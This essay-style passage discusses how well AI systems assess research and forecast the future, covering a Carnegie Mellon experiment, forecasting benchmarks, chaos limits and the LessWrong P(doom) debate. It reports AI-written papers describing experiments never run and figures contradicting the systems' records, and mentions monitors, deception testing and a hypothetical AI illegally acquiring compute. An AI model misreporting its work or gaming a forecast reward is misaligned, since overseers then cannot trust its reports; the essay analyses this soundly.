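AI systems have done badly in tests of less structured research. Inc. Russia describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Specialists from US national laboratories set the problems, and the systems had powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. Most of those 114 described work that the system had not done. Some papers also gave figures that contradicted the system's records.

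OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, reviewing each one four times, so the experiment was also a small test of AI peer review. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research in every case, and on scientific quality in about two-thirds. That may be respectable for a reviewer, given that the researchers in TASTE began with 53% agreement. But GPT-6 Astra had also written some of the papers, including 11 of the 21 that passed. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas when predicting results, but grading finished papers is a different task, and a separate judge would have been better.

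One of the systems detected the false claims, so the failures don't show that AI systems can't detect such claims in a paper. The systems that wrote the papers either didn't check their work or ignored what they found. In TasteVal, by contrast, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. A program scored those models' work and monitors read their messages, so inventing an experiment would have gained them nothing. An AGI's assessments would need similar checks, at least until people had good reason to trust its reports.

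Even when an AI system works honestly, it can misjudge its own work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assessment of its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, after teams of specialists had used it on two difficult biology projects. Most participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated minor variations on existing work as new. Anthropic describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". An assessor with this fault could mistake a repeated old idea for new support for a hypothesis.

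### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. AI now does very well on verifiable tasks. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them for less than $3 each. The AI proofs of 2026 are verifiable too, because a computer can check a proof.

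Part of the difference comes from training. A developer can give a model thousands of physics problems and reward correct answers until the model improves. Doing the same for research proposals requires paying experts to judge them, and the experts often disagree.

Checkable answers also help when people use the model. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. In 500 attempts, the model will produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time, and a reliable test will identify it. Without a test, an answer picked at random from the 500 still has only a 1% chance of being right. A model could therefore achieve far more with ciphers than with research proposals, even if it is no better at reasoning about them, because solutions to ciphers are easier to check.

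Part of the gap may also come from how the two abilities are measured. A perfect solver would score 100% on the physics problems, but on the assumptions above, a perfect judge of proposals would score only 87% on TASTE. Comparing 98% with 60% therefore exaggerates the difference in ability, though the different maximum scores can't account for the whole gap.

"Verifiable" is also too broad a word, because what matters is whether a result can be verified cheaply and quickly. A laboratory can measure a chemical yield, but doing so is slow and expensive, and the agents in Science Prediction Universe predicted yields and other laboratory results poorly. SciPredict's 405 questions took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about $830 each. That money paid only for writing questions about finished experiments, which other people had already funded.

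If missing feedback is the main cause, more feedback should narrow the gap. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tried this by training small models to predict which of two ideas in AI research performed better, using 11,488 pairs of ideas with results recorded on 724 public leaderboards. Similar records exist for many experiments in computing. Drug companies and chemistry laboratories also have comparable records, including of unpublished failures, and a developer could train on those if the owners agreed to share them.

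Some feedback will stay slow, because nobody can quickly learn whether a proposal would have led to an important discovery, particularly if nobody carries it out. Developers could train an AI to match experts' opinions instead, but it would learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. Slow feedback would therefore make it hard for developers to train an AGI to assess such proposals, and hard for anybody else to tell how well it was doing, though it wouldn't prevent an AGI from assessing them.

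Physicists have long faced a similar difficulty, because they can't look up whether a new particle exists. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists build simulations in which they know the truth, then check whether their methods recover it. A physicist can add a made-up particle to simulated data and see whether an AI system finds it, or leave the particle out and see whether the system reports one anyway. Such tests can measure the system's error rates before anyone uses it on real data. But a simulation contains only what physicists thought to include, so a system could pass every test and still misread a kind of event nobody had imagined.

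## Can hypotheses about the future be settled in advance?

Anyone can test the hypothesis that it will rain in Paris next Tuesday by waiting until Wednesday. Waiting settles most hypotheses about the future, but people need forecasts before they act. Some obstacles to knowing the answer early come from physics, and others arise because people make discoveries and react to forecasts.

### Twelve bounces

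Heninger (2023), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, describes a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces perfectly, and simple geometry determines its whole path. Even so, a tiny error about where the ball starts ruins any long prediction:

1. Suppose the prediction puts the ball a small distance d to one side of its real path.
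2. The real ball then hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius.
3. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the predicted and real paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R.
4. Over the distance L to the next disk, the error grows to at least d × 2L/R.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next one. Measuring five times as precisely allows us to predict one more bounce. A camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would let us predict about three bounces, and a measurement a million times finer would add only about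 nine.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum. For something as heavy as a pinball, this allows far more precision than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the smallest possible error when he limits any intelligence to predicting 12 bounces. Physicists already detect movements of 40 kg mirrors that are thousands of times smaller than a proton. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the smallest possible starting error at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. The limit for a real machine is probably lower, because heat makes the atoms in the disks jiggle by much more than that. Whichever figure is right, a cleverer assessor could not remove the limit.

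Systems like this, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, are called chaotic. On the truth reading, hypotheses about their behavior far enough in the future cannot be settled in advance.

### Odds and steering

An assessor who can't predict what a chaotic system will do on a given occasion can often still predict how frequently each outcome will occur. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a forecast based on what the weather is usually like in that place at that time of year. That horizon has since moved a little. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast model beat the leading conventional system at forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Historical records remain useful however far ahead the forecast is. If it has rained on 40%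 of early December days in some city, 40% is a sensible forecast for 5 December next year, and reading the evidence well requires no more than that.

Heninger and Johnson warn that this doesn't always work. In some chaotic systems the frequencies themselves drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. Records of the past would then be a poor guide even to the odds. A superintelligence might still find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

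A second reply is that an agent can often avoid the unpredictable parts of the world. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, instead of calculating a long series of bounces. Engineers can do something similar with a double pendulum, which swings chaotically if left alone but stands upright if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough.

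Chaos is a poor reason to think that an AGI could not plan much better than people, because the same reasoning would imply that people can't plan, and they plainly can. An AGI would have little advantage only if people had already found nearly all of the world's predictable patterns, and nobody has shown that they have.

Steering is less useful for assessment, because it lets an agent make a hypothesis true without finding out whether it would have been true anyway. A doctor who treats a patient, for example, can become confident that the patient will recover, but doesn't learn what would have happened without the treatment. Rewarding an AGI for accurate forecasts is also dangerous, since the AGI could earn the reward by making people's lives more predictable.

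### How predictable are people?

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different decisions. If it does, some human choices are unpredictable in principle, and a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate.

In 2020 Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half the families and used others to test the predictions.

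The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error was about 11% smaller than if the average had been guessed for every child, and an R² of 0.05 means that it was less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best complicated ones.

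The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors about the same families. This suggests that the data lacked something important about those families, and that a better method would not have helped much. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because 4,242 families is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact.

To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. In a 2024 paper, they divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few cases to work out how the variables relate to the outcome, and more data would reduce it. The other part would remain even if that relationship were known perfectly, because families with identical records can still have different outcomes. For example, a teacher may take an interest in one child, and a car crash may injure another child's mother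 after the last survey.

An AGI might reduce both parts. It could learn from whole populations and might have access to richer records, such as messages and school essays. Life2vec, a model trained on Danish national records, was better than earlier methods at predicting which middle-aged adults would die within four years, though it still made many errors. But a record made when a child is nine cannot include a crash that happens when she is twelve. Societies are often easier to predict than their members, for the same reason that climate is easier to predict than weather. A life insurer can estimate how many of its million customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

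### AI against expert forecasters

In forecasting tests, forecasters give probabilities for events such as a central bank cutting interest rates by March. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

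In 2023 GPT-4 did no better than that in a live tournament. The following year, researchers launched ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives its early results:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown the crowd's forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
| Best model, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |

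Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. As an illustration of the gap, a forecaster who was always equally confident, and whose confidence was justified, would score about 0.096 if right 89% of the time and about 0.136 if right 84% of the time.

These were models from 2024. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081 on a version of the score that adjusts for question difficulty. It estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), citing studies from 2025, says the gap has narrowed but not closed. One of those studies found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than someone who knew only how often such questions turn out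 yes. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results don't show that they still trail the experts.

Tests on past events are easier to run, but a model's training data may include the results, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't make it reason as if it had never seen them. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided this problem by having four leading models forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches before it was played. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of $100.

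None of the four had a better Brier score than the betting market. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their returns on the bets ranged from −18% to +10%. Luck could explain much of that range, because the return on 104 even-money bets is typically about 10 percentage points above or below the expected return.

Failing to beat the market is a minor shortcoming, because bookmakers' odds already reflect most of what the public knows about the teams, and a perfect assessor with the same information might do only slightly better. If the stronger team has a 70% chance of winning, the ideal forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score on that question is 0.21. As with laboratory experiments, nobody knows the best achievable score.

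A single result is also hard to learn from. After wrong picks, one model attributed the error to its own reasoning 36% of the time and another did so 86% of the time, even though their picks were nearly identical. Either might have been right, because a team with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether the 70% was a mistake.

### Predicting discoveries

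In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that predicting the course of history is impossible in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could work out today what they will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. He said that this applies to calculating machines as well as people, and to whole societies of either.

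The argument is sound if it concerns the content of a discovery, but it is still possible to forecast that a discovery will happen. In 2025 somebody could have forecast that AI systems would soon prove famous conjectures, without knowing how the proofs would go. It is also possible for one thinker to predict what another will find. An AGI might know which theorem a mathematician will prove next year because it has already proved the theorem itself. But it couldn't predict its own future discoveries this way, and as AI systems do more of the world's research, more of what matters about the future will depend on their own discoveries.

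Knowing roughly when discoveries will come is often not enough to predict their effects. A forecaster in 1935 who correctly expected great advances in physics within ten years would have had little reason to predict that a single bomb would destroy a city. Popper accepted that his argument leaves many social forecasts possible, including some in economics. The argument counts mainly against long-range forecasts in fields where new ideas could change the outcome.

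### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. Suppose a town's residents dislike crowds, so that when the local paper forecasts that x% of them will go to the beach on Saturday, (80 − 0.6x)% actually go. If the paper forecasts 80%, only 32% go, but a forecast of 50% is correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast of this kind always exists if people's response changes continuously with the forecast.

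When people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be more than one correct forecast, or none. Suppose depositors will panic if a trusted forecaster gives their bank more than a 20% chance of failing. If they panic, the chance is 90%, and if they stay calm, it is 2%. Either 2% or 90% would be correct if published, so the forecaster's choice between them determines the bank's actual risk. Now suppose instead that the government will rescue the bank if the published figure is above 50%. With a rescue, the chance of failure is 5%, and without one it is 80%. No published figure can then be correct, because any figure above 50% triggers the rescue and is too high, while any other figure prevents the rescue and is too low.

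A forecaster could avoid both problems by keeping the estimate private, but then nobody else could use it. Published warnings are hard to score because people act on them. If an AGI published a high estimate of some danger and governments responded well, the danger might never occur, and the forecast would look wrong.

### The dispute over AI risk

In February 2026, these questions came up in an argument on the forum LessWrong about "P(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power could not find a single correct value for P(doom) from the evidence so far.

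The essay calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure on the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical. Astronomers agree about how orbits work, and each new observation narrows the range of possible paths, even if no one has ever seen such an asteroid hit.

With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. The essay takes the images for its two frameworks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. The essay notes that Bostrom works out what would follow from risks between 1% and 99%, and doesn't claim to know the actual risk. It treats each framework as a programming language, so the choice of framework affects the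 priors as the choice of language affects Solomonoff's weights.

Suppose one group of detailed models gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and another group gives 1%. In the first language, the high-risk models start with 1,024 times as much weight as the low-risk models, and in the second the reverse is true. A reasoner who averages over all the models will estimate about 90% in the first language and about 1% in the second. If both groups predict the history of AI up to now equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and that evidence changes neither estimate. According to the essay, such an estimate mostly reflects the reasoner's choice of framework.

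It adds that new evidence may not bring the two sides closer to agreement. If an AI model finds many security flaws, one side may conclude that AI is getting out of control, and the other that governments will now take the danger seriously and regulate it.

A commenter asked how the essay's argument would apply to intelligent aliens whose planet had never been struck by a meteor, and who now saw one the size of the Moon heading for them. The aliens could surely predict the result from physics and geology. The commenter argued that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics likewise contain more than enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to settle the arguments about AI. Such a reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations atom by atom as they built superintelligence, and count how many survived.

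The author answered that the case of the aliens is like that of the asteroid, because everyone agrees on the mechanism. With AI, even a great deal of data doesn't help us choose between rival models if both predict it, and unlimited computing power can't supply the missing evidence. Even somebody who could foresee the position of every atom would still have to decide which arrangements count as doom.

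### Is the likelihood ratio close to 1?

One can easily contrive rival models for which the ratio is exactly 1 by changing what a model predicts from some future date onwards, as with "grue". This works for every hypothesis about the future, including the asteroid, so if such pairs made a probability non-canonical, no forecast would be canonical. The essay's argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that reasonable, uncontrived models of AI risk also predict the record equally well.

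That seems doubtful. Suppose one view is that training tends to produce systems that deceive people, and another is that it rarely does. What researchers find when they test today's models for deception is more likely under one view than the other. If a finding had an 80% chance under the first view and a 40% chance under the second, the ratio would be 2. Ten independent findings like that would give a ratio of about 1,000, and twenty about a million. In the example with two languages, a ratio of a million in favour of the low-risk models would bring both estimates down to about 1%.

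Real findings are rarely independent. People also adjust their views to fit what has already happened, so a view written down in December 2026 will fit the evidence up to then. To get an unbiased ratio, an assessor would have to use what each side predicted beforehand, and many of the older predictions about AI are too vague to score. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that researchers can measure when models behave deceptively and how often methods for controlling them fail, but that turning those results into a 15% chance of extinction takes a series of further judgements about things that have never happened.

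The two halves of the essay's argument are also hard to reconcile, because one requires the evidence to have almost no effect and the other requires it to have clear effects in opposite directions. According to the essay's mathematical appendix, the likelihood ratio between two fully specified models is the same in both languages. People can still update in opposite directions if each means a different set of models by "high risk", but then asking them to specify their models should remove part of the disagreement.

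The choice of language may also matter less than the essay assumes. In any language, a program that reproduces the record of the world so far has to reproduce a vast amount of writing about both deceptive machines and government institutions. It would therefore already contain both sets of ideas, and adding a future that used either set might take only a few more bits.

The commenter has the better case about the ideal reasoner. Whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive systems depends largely on what certain programs do, and somebody with unlimited computing power could find out by running them. The known laws of physics cover computers and brains well enough for the simulated civilisations to be informative. The simulations would give only a probability, because nobody knows the state of every brain and laboratory today, but two ideal reasoners would probably arrive at similar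 figures.

But no physical AGI could run those simulations. It would have to rely on theory, small experiments and comparisons with other technologies, as people do, and different starting assumptions could lead to very different estimates. The essay's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for real assessors than for the ideal one it describes. People who state their P(doom) today are probably largely reporting their priors.

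### What counts as doom?

The essay's other objection concerns a common definition of an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This means that there is some time after which humanity never recovers. No finite period of observation can establish that, just as none can establish that only finitely many swans are black. A program that classifies simulated futures has to stop at some point and give an answer, so it will misclassify some of them. The essay shows that reducing those errors would require information that no computation can produce.

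This is a real problem for the definition, but people can choose another one. "Fewer than a million people will be alive in 2100" is a hypothesis that anyone still around could check. It leaves out some outcomes that people fear, such as a permanent dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a way to keep the parts separate. If C is a specified catastrophe and E is any existential outcome, then:

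P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance, one in ten such catastrophes would be existential, and there is a 3% chance of an existential outcome without it, for instance through a gradual loss of control. The total chance of an existential outcome is then 2% plus 3%, or 5%. Two people with different totals can use the formula to find which part they disagree about, though the numbers themselves must come from elsewhere.

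### Finding evidence that would count

The LessWrong essay proposes that rival sides agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources by its own actions. If the high-risk view gives this a 30% chance each year and the low-risk view gives it 3%, seeing it happen shifts the odds tenfold towards the high-risk view. Each year without it multiplies the odds of the high-risk view by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, so five such years shift the odds about fivefold towards the low-risk view.

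The same calculation weakens the essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors intact. That could be true only of a high-risk view that expected a thousand safe years. A view that gives catastrophe a 5% chance each year loses a little support every year that nothing happens, and would have almost none left after a few centuries. (Some philosophers dispute this reasoning for catastrophes that would leave nobody to observe them.)

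Governments have to decide what to do before such evidence comes in. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they should not base decisions on these estimates, and points out that governments pay little attention to the risk of alien invasion. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that the estimates have little empirical evidence behind them, and recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. But an unreliable estimate can sometimes be good enough. Suppose a precaution would be worth taking at any risk above 1%. Disagreement about the risk makes no difference to the decision if every reasonable prior leads to an estimate between 5% and 50%, but it does if the estimates run from 0.01% to 50%.

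### Same present, different futures

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults about AI, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

As in the LessWrong essay, the two groups have similar beliefs about the present and very different beliefs about the future. Their disagreement doesn't show that the evidence fits both expectations equally well. Anthropic's staff may have seen models that the public hasn't. They also chose to work at an AI company, many of them probably because they already expected rapid progress, and many would benefit financially from it. Most members of the public have had little reason to study the question at all.

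People who study the question don't agree on short timelines either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is much broader than a single great discovery, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and the rest twenty years later. The panel answered in April and May, months before AI systems proved hundreds of open conjectures, and some members might give earlier dates now.

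The forecasts for 2030 should be among the easier ones to check, but Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery, and even then people can disagree about what "capable of" means. The two groups could still disagree in 2031 about who was right, unless somebody writes down beforehand what would count as a correct forecast and who will judge it.
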